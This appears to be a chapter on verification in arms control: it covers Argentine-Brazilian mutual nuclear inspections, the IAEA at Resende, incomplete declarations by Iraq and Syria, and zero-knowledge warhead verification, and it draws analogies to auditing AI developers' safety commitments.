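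A delayed release is visible too, at least to customers, but it is never complete in the way the hostages' departure was. A developer could launch the model the day after the attester certified the delay. It could also use the model internally during the delay, which outsiders might not notice. An attester would have to keep checking and would need access to the company's systems.

Deleting a dangerous model's weights looks more like the hostages' departure, since it happens at a definite time. But Algeria could count the hostages against a list of 52 names, while an attester who watches a company delete one set of weights may have no way to know whether another copy exists.

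Promises to keep weights secure or not to train a more capable model in secret are promises that something will not happen, so there is no event to certify. An attester can certify related facts, such as the result of an inspection on a given day, but those facts describe only the developer's practice at that time.

Other commitments, such as testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities, depend on judgements that nobody can settle by taking a second reading, the method the back-checkers used in Gujarat. The parties could tie payment to something observable instead, such as a minimum number of days of outside testing. The developer would then have a reason to provide the days, whether or not the testers could learn much in them. If payment depended on the evaluator's opinion, a mistaken opinion would release the money just as quickly as a correct one.

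## Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants

Argentina and Brazil spent decades hiding parts of their nuclear programmes from each other. They now inspect each other's plants repeatedly, because a promise not to build nuclear weapons must be kept indefinitely. The inspectors work for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries run jointly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear programmes around the world, inspects the same plants and draws its own conclusions.

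### From secret programmes to a joint agency

The most sensitive plants in both countries were for enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need a few per cent and weapons usually need about 90%, but the same type of machine can enrich uranium to either level.

In 1979 Brazil's military government set up a secret programme outside international safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Squassoni and Fite describe in *Brazil as Litmus Test* how the navy developed enrichment equipment and a submarine reactor, while the army worked on a reactor well suited to making plutonium for weapons. Argentina completed its own enrichment plant in 1983. José Sarney, the civilian who became Brazil's president in 1985, confirmed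 twenty years later that the military had wanted nuclear weapons to counter Argentina.

President José Sarney of Brazil met his Argentine counterpart, Raúl Alfonsín, at Puerto Iguazú in 1985, and in 1988 he arranged for Alfonsín to tour the Brazilian navy's pilot enrichment plant at Aramar. Brazil was showing its rival one of its most sensitive sites, though a visiting president could verify little there. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, revealed a secretly prepared nuclear test site and shovelled dirt into the shaft.

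Two months later the two governments announced a common accounting system and reciprocal inspections, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Their treaty of July 1991 banned nuclear explosives of any kind and established ABACC. In December they signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which the IAEA lists as in force from 4 March 1994. Brazil joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the global agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, only in 1998, years after it had accepted Argentine inspectors.

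### How the inspections work

Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material under shared rules, and ABACC checks those accounts. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, which ABACC says keeps the results impartial. Before a visit, the inspectors collect measuring equipment and metal seals from ABACC and learn about the plant. The plant's operator accompanies them on site. Afterwards, the inspectors write a report, return any seals they removed or did not use, and enter their data in ABACC's database.

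Cameras watch the plants between visits. There were 80 cameras in the two countries in 2024, and ABACC owned 47 of them, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). ABACC and the IAEA also carry out some joint inspections without warning, or at short notice on random dates.

The two countries share the work and the management almost equally. The news agency IPS reported that in 2009 Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentine sites and Argentines made 60 to Brazilian ones. Slides from ABACC (2019) show a governing commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians, with one official from each country in each technical area. The slides also show about 50 inspectors from each country, none of them permanent staff.

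Mutual inspection gives each government good reason to believe what it learns. Argentina had more to fear from a Brazilian bomb than almost any other country, so an Argentine inspector had little reason to overlook signs of one. In Kydd's terms, the attester shared the listener's stake. Many of the inspectors also knew the technology from their own country's programme. They reported to ABACC rather than to their own government, but Argentine officials helped to run ABACC, so it would have been hard to hide findings from them.

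Neither side could easily obstruct the other, either. If Brazil had turned Argentine inspectors away, Argentina could have done the same the next week.

### Why other countries still wanted the IAEA

The US or Japanese government could not rely on ABACC in the same way. Having Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's plants prevents either from clearing itself, but it would not prevent them from agreeing to overlook each other's violations. There is no sign that they ever did. But as their military rivalry faded, each had less reason to suspect the other, and outsiders had less reason to treat them as each other's critics.

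Argentina and Brazil also shared an interest in limiting what outsiders saw. Squassoni and Fite recall that both used to disparage IAEA inspections as intrusive while hiding work with military uses. In 2005 neither had signed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access to look for undeclared nuclear activities. One Brazilian diplomat said in 2004 that such measures "were not necessary" for an open democracy with Brazil's record of compliance. That argument concerned Brazil's sincerity and did not help outsiders check its practice.

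The four-party agreement deals with possible collusion by adding an attester from outside the region, the IAEA. Its preamble, published by ABACC, takes the two countries' common system as the basis for IAEA safeguards and says that all four parties want to avoid unnecessary duplication. But the IAEA also has to make its own measurements to reach independent conclusions, and Squassoni and Fite identify this as a key tension in the design. By 2010 the two agencies were sharing equipment and costs and following common procedures, according to Peixoto's slides in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (2010). This saves money and spares the plants some disruption, but a fault in a shared instrument could mislead both agencies.

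In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology. Buyers would normally need an additional protocol, but until they had one, the group would accept a regional arrangement like ABACC's instead. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes ABACC's arrangement as a "strict model" of inspections, with personnel from both countries taking part.

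ABACC's supporters can fairly cite the rule as recognition. The rule is weaker evidence that ABACC and the IAEA together can find everything an additional protocol would help the IAEA find. The group works by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil are both members, so either could have blocked the rule.

Two AI developers could exchange inspectors in the same way, and each would probably learn a lot about the other. But both might want to avoid regulation, so a government would need its own evaluator working alongside them and taking separate measurements.

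### What Brazil hid at Resende

In 2004 Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over how much inspectors needed to see. Brazil was finishing a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, with centrifuges its navy had designed. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the slightly lighter uranium-235 can be drawn off, and a plant pipes many centrifuges together in groups called cascades.

IAEA inspectors who visited early that year found parts of the plant covered up. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil said its centrifuges were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw them. Brazil offered to let the inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the area around it. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil also reportedly worried about unannounced visits, because two hours would not be long enough to cover the sensitive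 parts.

Brazil's offer was reasonable, within limits, because an inspector can learn a lot without seeing a centrifuge. Suppose a plant takes in 900 kg of natural uranium, which contains about 6.4 kg of uranium-235. It produces 100 kg of fuel-grade uranium at 4%, which contains 4 kg of uranium-235, and 800 kg of leftover uranium at 0.3%, which contains 2.4 kg. The amount of uranium-235 coming out matches the amount going in. If the operator had secretly kept 10 kg of the product, the inspector's total for the output would be about 0.4 kg short.

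But the sums cover only the uranium that the inspector knows about. If an operator secretly brought in another 900 kg and took the products out by an unmonitored route, the declared figures would still balance. Undeclared material was a much larger problem in Iraq and Syria. At Resende, the possibility of undeclared material made centrifuge capacity important, because an operator who understated it could have spare machines for secret work. Critics cited by Squassoni and Fite pointed out that the IAEA's usual approach to such plants did not measure each centrifuge's capacity.

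To make weapons-grade uranium, an operator would typically have to reconnect the cascades or feed enriched uranium through them again. An inspector who can see the pipes and valves is more likely to notice either.

Some outsiders doubted Brazil's explanation. Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants. Rumours also persisted that Brazil was hiding the origin of its design, which it might have obtained covertly from the European company Urenco or from Pakistan. Brazil said the technology was entirely its own. The panels would have looked the same whether Brazil was protecting a trade secret, concealing an old purchase or hiding spare capacity, so they were poor evidence for any of these.

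*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (Palmer and Milhollin, 2004) warned that the plant could fuel several nuclear weapons a year if Brazil configured it to, and that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. Brazil angrily rejected such estimates.

### The compromise

The head of Brazil's nuclear commission, quoted by the Arms Control Association, said that by October the IAEA had stopped asking for "total and unrestricted access". Brazil agreed to show the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that three inspectors spent 19 October at the plant to find out whether these limits would impede their work.

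Arms inspectors call this kind of arrangement managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. The inspectors at Resende had to decide for themselves whether they could reach a sound conclusion without seeing Brazil's secrets. They did not have to decide whether those secrets were worth protecting.

Inspectors returned in mid-November to verify the plant's design. Brazil then announced that it had met the conditions for starting operations, but an IAEA spokeswoman said the agency still had not finished its assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. On 25 November the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed an agreement in principle. He said it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*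 (2005).

Neither side seems to have published the full terms. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep the centrifuges' bearings covered in the first of the plant's four modules, but had to redesign the casings for the later ones. The bearings were the part that Brazil considered unique. The plan also added seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium gas entered and left the cascades. Brazil began testing the plant with uranium in February 2005 and, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, inaugurated it on 6 May 2006.

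IAEA officials were reportedly confident in this approach. It gave them a good basis for saying that the uranium Brazil declared at Resende was accounted for, a weaker basis for estimating the plant's full capacity, and little evidence of where the design came from. No inspection could show whether a future government would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and use the plant for weapons.

Squassoni and Fite nevertheless saw no reason in 2005 to doubt Brazil's basic commitment. One of their reasons was the end of its military competition with Argentina, which inspectors at Resende could not have measured.

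Managed access would suit some AI safety practices. If the access records were complete, an evaluator could check who had copied a model's weights without learning how the developer trained the model. But the evaluator would have no equivalent of the uranium balance to test whether the records were complete, because copying weights, unlike removing uranium, doesn't reduce what the developer has left.

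### Brazil's submarine fuel

Brazil's navy is still trying to build a nuclear-powered submarine, which would carry only conventional weapons. Its fuel would be harder to inspect than the uranium at Resende was. The IAEA can monitor uranium entering and leaving a factory, but submarine fuel spends years inside a reactor whose design is a military secret, on a vessel whose movements are also secret.

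Article 13 of the four-party agreement allows "special procedures" for nuclear material while it is in use for propulsion. Brazil must agree the procedures with the IAEA and promise not to use the material for weapons during that time. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that Brazil made its proposal in May 2022 and the IAEA presented its own later that year. As of November 2024, the parties were still discussing how to inspect a prototype reactor on land and protect classified information about the fuel. Their practical progress included a procedure for checking the prototype's design during construction, which they tested in September 2024.

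A year later, Japan told the IAEA's board that the talks had accelerated and that the agency was regularly checking the design (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Australia told the board that IAEA staff should work out the arrangement without outside political influence, and that the board should then consider it (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). Australia has a stake in the precedent because it plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines itself.

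In March 2026 there was still no deadline for an agreement. In a Correio Braziliense interview, *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, opposed an additional protocol and said that Brazil could not negotiate over anything that compromised its defence. He hoped to have the prototype reactor running within five years and to launch the submarine in 2037.

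## Iraq and Syria: inspectors who could confirm only what was declared

At Resende, the inspectors' sums would still have balanced if an operator had secretly brought in extra uranium. Iraq in the 1980s and Syria after 2013 actually hid weapons or the plants for making them. Both governments left these off the lists they gave inspectors, who confirmed much of what was listed.

### How inspectors check a declaration

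Suppose a plant declares 200 cans of highly enriched uranium, each holding 2.5 kg of uranium-235. An inspector counts the cans and compares their labels with the plant's accounts. She measures the contents of some of them, because a can with the right label may hold something else. She puts a numbered seal on each can she measures so that on her next visit she can check the seal instead of measuring again.

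The number of cans she measures depends on how much missing uranium would matter. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An operator who wanted 25 kg from this plant would have to empty ten cans. The IAEA also has to choose how much risk of missing all ten it will accept. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group recommended values for both in 1977, but as provisional planning guidelines rather than requirements.

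An approximate rule then gives the size of the sample:

n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

*N* is the number of cans, *r* is the number the operator has falsified, and *b* is the accepted chance of missing every falsified can. If the inspector picks *n* cans at random, her chance of missing any given falsified can is 1 − *n*/*N*, and her chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)ʳ. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the rule.

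If ten of 200 cans are falsified, the inspector must measure about 41 to limit the chance of missing all ten to 10%. Krieger and Burr compare this kind of approximation with the exact formula in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. In this example, the exact formula also gives 41.

The operator might instead take a tenth of the uranium from each of 100 cans. The inspector would then need to measure only about five cans for the same chance of picking a falsified one, but she would need an instrument precise enough to detect that a tenth was missing. Inspectors therefore take many quick measurements and a few precise ones.

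The 90% chance of detection holds only if the operator has falsified at least ten cans. If he emptied just one, a sample of 41 would include it about 20% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the list of 200 cans is complete. If the operator keeps another 50 cans in a building he never declared, the inspector could measure all 200 declared cans and learn nothing about the other 50. An evaluator who sampled an AI developer's list of training runs would likewise miss any run that the developer left off.

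### What Iraq left out

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. Some of it was highly enriched uranium. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the inspectors again found that the fuel was all there.

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons work and gave inspectors much wider access than before. They found a large secret programme. Iraq had been building electromagnetic machines to enrich uranium, an old method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb. It was also developing centrifuges and designing a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. In June 1991, Iraqi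 soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors were photographing lorries carrying enrichment equipment away.

The inspectors later learned that Iraq had also planned to use the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from the fuel for a bomb, but the bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 interrupted the work. The inspectors had been right in November that the fuel was still there, but they could not tell what the government intended to do with it.

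The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 by approving a model for the additional protocol, the agreement that Brazil still declines to sign. Before then, inspectors had mostly visited agreed points at declared plants. A state with an additional protocol must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. The IAEA can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice or less, and it can take swabs elsewhere to look for the tiny particles that enrichment leaves behind.

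These powers make a hidden plant easier to find, but the IAEA can't put a figure like 90% on its chance of finding one. The sampling rule requires the total number of items, and nobody outside the government knows how many undeclared buildings there are.

### Syria's chemical declaration

In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, to avoid airstrikes, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the convention, was to verify what Syria declared and oversee the destruction of the declared weapons.

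President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 41 facilities at 23 sites (Al-Bab, 2025) and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). An international operation removed the chemicals from Syria in 2014, during the civil war, and destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

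Many people took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left. In July 2014, US Secretary of State John Kerry said on television that the deal had got all of them out. Al-Bab describes similar claims on social media and points out that the OPCW's certification covered only the weapons Syria had declared.

The OPCW never confirmed that Syria's declaration was complete, and spent the next decade questioning it. By September 2021 Syria had amended the declaration 17 times because of what investigators had found, according to Al-Bab (2021). The OPCW raised 26 issues with Syria and had resolved only seven by May 2026. The remaining 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In that report the OPCW confirmed that the declared chemicals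 were gone, but said it still could not consider the declaration "accurate and complete".

### Sarin attacks in 2017

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. That October, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. The investigation's mandate ran out soon afterwards because Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension. In June 2018 the OPCW's members decided that it should identify attackers itself, and it set up a team to do so.

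In April 2020 this team reported on three attacks at Ltamenah, about 15 km from Khan Shaykhun. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin there on 24 and 30 March 2017 and chlorine on 25 March. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction.

The sarin that the Syrian air force dropped in 2017 cast doubt on Syria's declaration without investigators having to find a hidden store. If Syria had declared everything and the OPCW had overseen its destruction, the air force should have had no sarin left. Syria had either kept some back or made more, and in both cases it had not told the inspectors.

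In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the March 2017 attacks, along with any chemical weapons it still had. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended several of its rights. The Syrian government denied using chemical weapons. Russia continued to argue that the OPCW was dragging out the case for political reasons, including at the Security Council in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

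### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. The OPCW had information that over 100 places might have been involved in chemical weapons work, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site before anyone could account for them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

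In May 2026, inspectors made their largest find, dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents, at sites in the northern coastal and central areas. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number of bombs and rockets at more than 70. He says the inspectors also recovered sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabilising chemical that had already linked government forces to the attacks on Ghouta and Ltamenah. At the Security Council in September, the American representative said the bombs and rockets resembled those used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta.

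In June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency, says this was the first such destruction since 2014. In early November the inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

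These discoveries prove that Assad's declaration was incomplete and seriously weaken Russia's claim that the OPCW had been inventing reasons to keep the case open. They don't show how much nerve agent he kept. According to ThePrint, the 42 bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions and other equipment.

Abdulghany writes that the OPCW has confirmed the declaration was a deliberate fraud, but in May the OPCW reported only that it had found undeclared munitions and was still analysing the chemicals and equipment. Deliberate concealment is still the most likely explanation. An army in a civil war could lose track of a few old shells, but these weapons were at several sites and resembled those used in the attacks.

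The inspectors succeeded in 2026 largely because Syria's new government wanted the weapons found. It arranged access and, by June, had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Syria*. It also had a political interest in exposing its predecessor, so its help with Assad's weapons is weaker evidence of how open it would be about its own conduct.

Nobody can yet say the list is complete. France told the Security Council in June that the discovery was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme. In October the Syrian foreign minister said Assad's government had hidden or destroyed records and that land mines were slowing the work, according to Arab News.

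### Did the attestations fail?

The inspectors' statements were accurate in both countries. Iraq's declared fuel was where the IAEA said it was, and Syria's declared chemicals were destroyed. On this view, the fault lay with readers who assumed that statements about part of a programme covered all of it.

That defence works better for the OPCW than for the IAEA. The OPCW warned governments for years that Syria's declaration had gaps, so anyone who took its certification as proof that Syria had disarmed ignored the OPCW's own reports.

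In Iraq, the IAEA had given no comparable warning. Its agreement covered all of the country's nuclear material, declared or not, and the IAEA could ask for special inspections if it thought its information was inadequate. It had never used this power to look for an undeclared site. Its member states had also preferred limited inspections that did not intrude on their own industries. So although the IAEA's statements were true, the inspection system failed to do what the treaty's members needed.

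The IAEA still issues narrow statements, but words them carefully. For India, Israel and Pakistan, it concluded in 2024 only that items "to which safeguards had been applied remained in peaceful activities", Nuclear Engineering International reports. This is unlikely to mislead anyone, because all three countries are widely understood to have nuclear weapons outside those inspections. Before 1991, most readers had no comparable knowledge of what Iraq was doing outside inspections.

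A clean report on declared material was very weak evidence against a secret programme, because a government hiding weapons has good reason to keep its declared material in order.

The inspections still had some value. While the IAEA monitored Iraq's reactor fuel, Iraq could not use it without a serious risk of being caught, so it spent years and a great deal of money trying to enrich its own uranium. Assad's forces could no longer use the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

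An evaluator at an AI company could avoid misleading readers by reporting on completeness separately, as the OPCW did. The evaluator might say that all 41 training runs it sampled followed the company's safety rules, and then describe how it looked for unlisted runs. For example, it could compare the computing time used by the listed runs with the capacity of the company's data centres. A large gap would suggest that something was missing from the list, much as the sarin at Khan Shaykhun suggested that Syria's declaration was incomplete. But the comparison would miss a run on rented computers that the company hadn't disclosed.

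## Checking a nuclear warhead without learning its design

Inspectors in Iraq and Syria could at least measure what the governments had declared. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads will not let foreign inspectors measure them in detail, because that would reveal their design. The inspectors, in turn, worry that the country could keep its warheads and hand over convincing dummies.

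American and Russian treaties largely avoided the problem by limiting deployed strategic weapons, since inspectors could count the silos, submarines and bombers that carried them. But a treaty that also covered warheads in storage would need a way to identify the warheads themselves, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

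### Gamma rays from a Soviet cruiser

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested seven types of radiation detector on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser, in the Black Sea near Yalta. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had organised the experiment. Nuclear-armed cruise missiles often look the same as conventional ones, and the organisers wanted to know whether inspectors could still enforce limits on them at sea. The Soviet hosts said that one launch tube held a nuclear-armed missile and that the ship carried no other nuclear weapons.

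*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports the results from one of the American detectors. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons, emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which this detector could tell apart. The Americans placed it on the launch tube above the warhead for a total of 24 minutes. It registered about 393 gamma rays a second, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck. Some of the energies matched uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The researchers calculated that they could probably have identified both materials from four metres away.

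They fitted various models of a warhead to the readings to find out how much the readings revealed. Many designs fitted, with anything from 3 to 6 kg of plutonium, so they concluded that measurements taken from only a few places and for less than an hour could not reveal sensitive details of the design. But the readings also included signs of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have enriched uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel. A government might reasonably want to keep such information about its production secret.

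The experiment offered much less protection against cheating. The Americans knew in advance which tube to measure, and a crude dummy containing some uranium and plutonium might have produced similar gamma rays. Fetter and colleagues also acknowledge that a thick layer of tungsten inside the tube could have hidden the warhead, although inspectors could check for the tungsten.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the information barrier

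A more detailed measurement would make dummies easier to spot but would also reveal more of the design. Engineers have tried to avoid this trade-off with an information barrier, a device that automatically analyses a detector's secret readings and shows the inspector only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. Both sides agree on what the device may reveal before either knows the result, whereas a company that redacts an evaluator's report already knows what the evaluator found.

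The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, its purpose was to let the two countries put material from nuclear weapons under IAEA monitoring indefinitely, while the material was still in a classified form.

The experts chose to check a few general properties, or attributes, that the governments were willing to reveal. One instrument would count neutrons to estimate how much plutonium a container held, and another would measure gamma rays to check the plutonium's mix of isotopes. If the agreed minimum were 2 kg of plutonium, containers with 4 kg and 5 kg would both turn the light green, and the inspector would not know which held more.

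However, Glaser and colleagues point out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly how much it can cheat and still pass. In this example, it could remove almost 2 kg from the first container. The template method, which compares each item with a reference warhead, would detect this, but the host would have to bring a classified object to the inspection.

The three parties produced a workable approach to the equipment and a model legal agreement, which Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think could still be the basis for a future arrangement. But elections had brought new leaders to power in both countries, and Shea writes that their administrations decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away". The IAEA never began the inspections. Scientists continued to develop the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

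### Why neither side trusts the box

The secret readings still exist inside an information barrier, so both sides have to trust its electronics. The host fears that the inspector has added a component that stores or transmits the readings, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged the box to show a green light whatever the container holds. Each would like to examine the box alone, but could then tamper with it. An inspector who takes it home after a measurement may be able to recover the readings, and a host who keeps it between inspections has plenty of time to alter it.

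Britain and Norway tried to reduce these fears by designing the box together. They began the research in 2007, according to slides from the UK government (2012). Hoibraten (2011) describes it as the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without had worked together on verifying warhead dismantlement. They also had a legal reason for secrecy, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping countries without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, acquire them.

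Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection with their roles reversed. Norway played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a warhead, and Britain played a non-nuclear country that wanted to verify the dismantlement. In December 2008 the British team visited the mock-up facilities in Norway, and the two sides negotiated what the inspectors would be allowed to do. The inspectors returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement of an imaginary warhead, and the teams tried out two jointly designed information barriers in what the UK government (2010) calls the first field test of the technology.

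Both sides know what the box should contain because they designed it together, but that doesn't prove that the box in the room matches the design. Glaser and colleagues note that the inspector still has to check this at the start of every inspection, because the host has probably had custody of the box. The two sides could build several boxes and let the inspector choose one at random to take apart. She would then have some confidence in the others, but she still could not open the one that had measured the warhead.

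The people involved can also lose confidence in a process even if the equipment is sound. The United States and Britain held their own dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011, with participants playing the host and the inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt.

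### A measurement with nothing secret in it

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to do without the secret readings. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a sealed container holds the same thing as a second container, which the inspector already believes holds a real warhead.

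The host shines a beam of neutrons through each container at detectors on the other side. The materials in the warhead block some of the neutrons, so the readings would normally form an image of its insides, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons before the inspection, so that each one starts with some counts already on it.

Suppose the two sides agree that one detector should finish with 10,000 counts, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in the way. The host knows that its warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 3,000, so it preloads the detector with 7,000 and keeps that number secret. After the measurement, the inspector sees a total of about 10,000, which she already expected, so she has learned nothing about the warhead.

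Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. The inspector should therefore see 10,000, give or take 100. If the host has substituted a dummy that raises the count to about 10,600, the total will be six standard deviations too high. A real warhead would produce a total that high only about once in a billion measurements.

A better dummy might add 3,100 counts. The total would then be only 100 counts, or one standard deviation, too high, and the inspector could not tell the dummy from a real warhead with one measurement. But over repeated measurements, the excess grows faster than the random variation. After 36 measurements, the excess would be 3,600 counts and the standard deviation of the combined total would be 600, so this dummy's total would also be six standard deviations too high.

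Even the random variation in the total could reveal how many counts the warhead added. If the host preloaded exactly 7,000 counts every time, only the warhead's 3,000 would vary, giving the total a standard deviation of about 55. An inspector could square 55 to recover roughly 3,000. Glaser, Barak and Goldston therefore require the preload to vary at random too (*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*). Its standard deviation is about 84, and the two sources of variation combine to give the expected 100 (√(84² + 55²) ≈ 100).

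The host could still try to cheat by preloading 6,400 counts for a dummy that adds 3,600. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which detector goes with which container. Suppose the host has prepared one detector with 7,000 counts for the real warhead and another with 6,400 for the dummy. If the inspector swaps them, the real warhead comes out at 9,400 and the dummy at 10,600, and she knows something is wrong. The host has a 50% chance of getting away with this once, but less than one chance in a thousand of doing so ten times in a row.

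The proposed detectors are tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and the two sides count the bubbles after the measurement. The detectors contain no electronics, so neither side can hide anything in a circuit.

### A laboratory test with metal cubes

The 2014 results came from calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then tested the idea with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. In place of a warhead, they used two-inch steel and aluminium cubes arranged under a metal hood. They put seven detectors behind the cubes and added up ten exposures, for an expected total of about 1,200 bubbles in each detector.

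An identical arrangement passed, with readings that differed from the expected total by no more than chance would explain. The researchers also tried four substitutes. Three clearly failed: a mirror image of the arrangement, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a less clear result. A genuine item would deviate from the expected total by as much as this one did about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers suggest a stricter threshold or repeated tests for differences this small.

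The test used no nuclear material and measured from only one angle. It is good evidence that the preloading works in practice, but not that the method would expose a dummy warhead designed to fool it.

### Sameness is not authenticity

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, reviewed the method for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They point out that the method proves only that the items are the same. If the host presented only empty containers, including the one supposed to hold the reference warhead, they would all match.

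Glaser and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployment site, and a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. But the reference must then be present at every later inspection, and someone has to make sure nobody swaps it between inspections. The inspector's confidence in the method therefore depends partly on ordinary seals and guards.

An honest host could also reveal secrets by accident. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the 7,000 preloaded counts and could work out that the warhead would have added 3,000. Repeating this for every detector would give her the image the method was supposed to hide. Marleau and colleagues warn that a slightly misaligned container could leak information too. They suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector cannot tell where each one had been.

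Other governments would also have to take the inspector's word for the result. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part in it, since anyone else may suspect the two parties of staging it. Marleau and colleagues note that this is a disadvantage in arms control, because both parties want to convince outsiders. Argentina and Brazil also had difficulty convincing outsiders before they brought in the IAEA.

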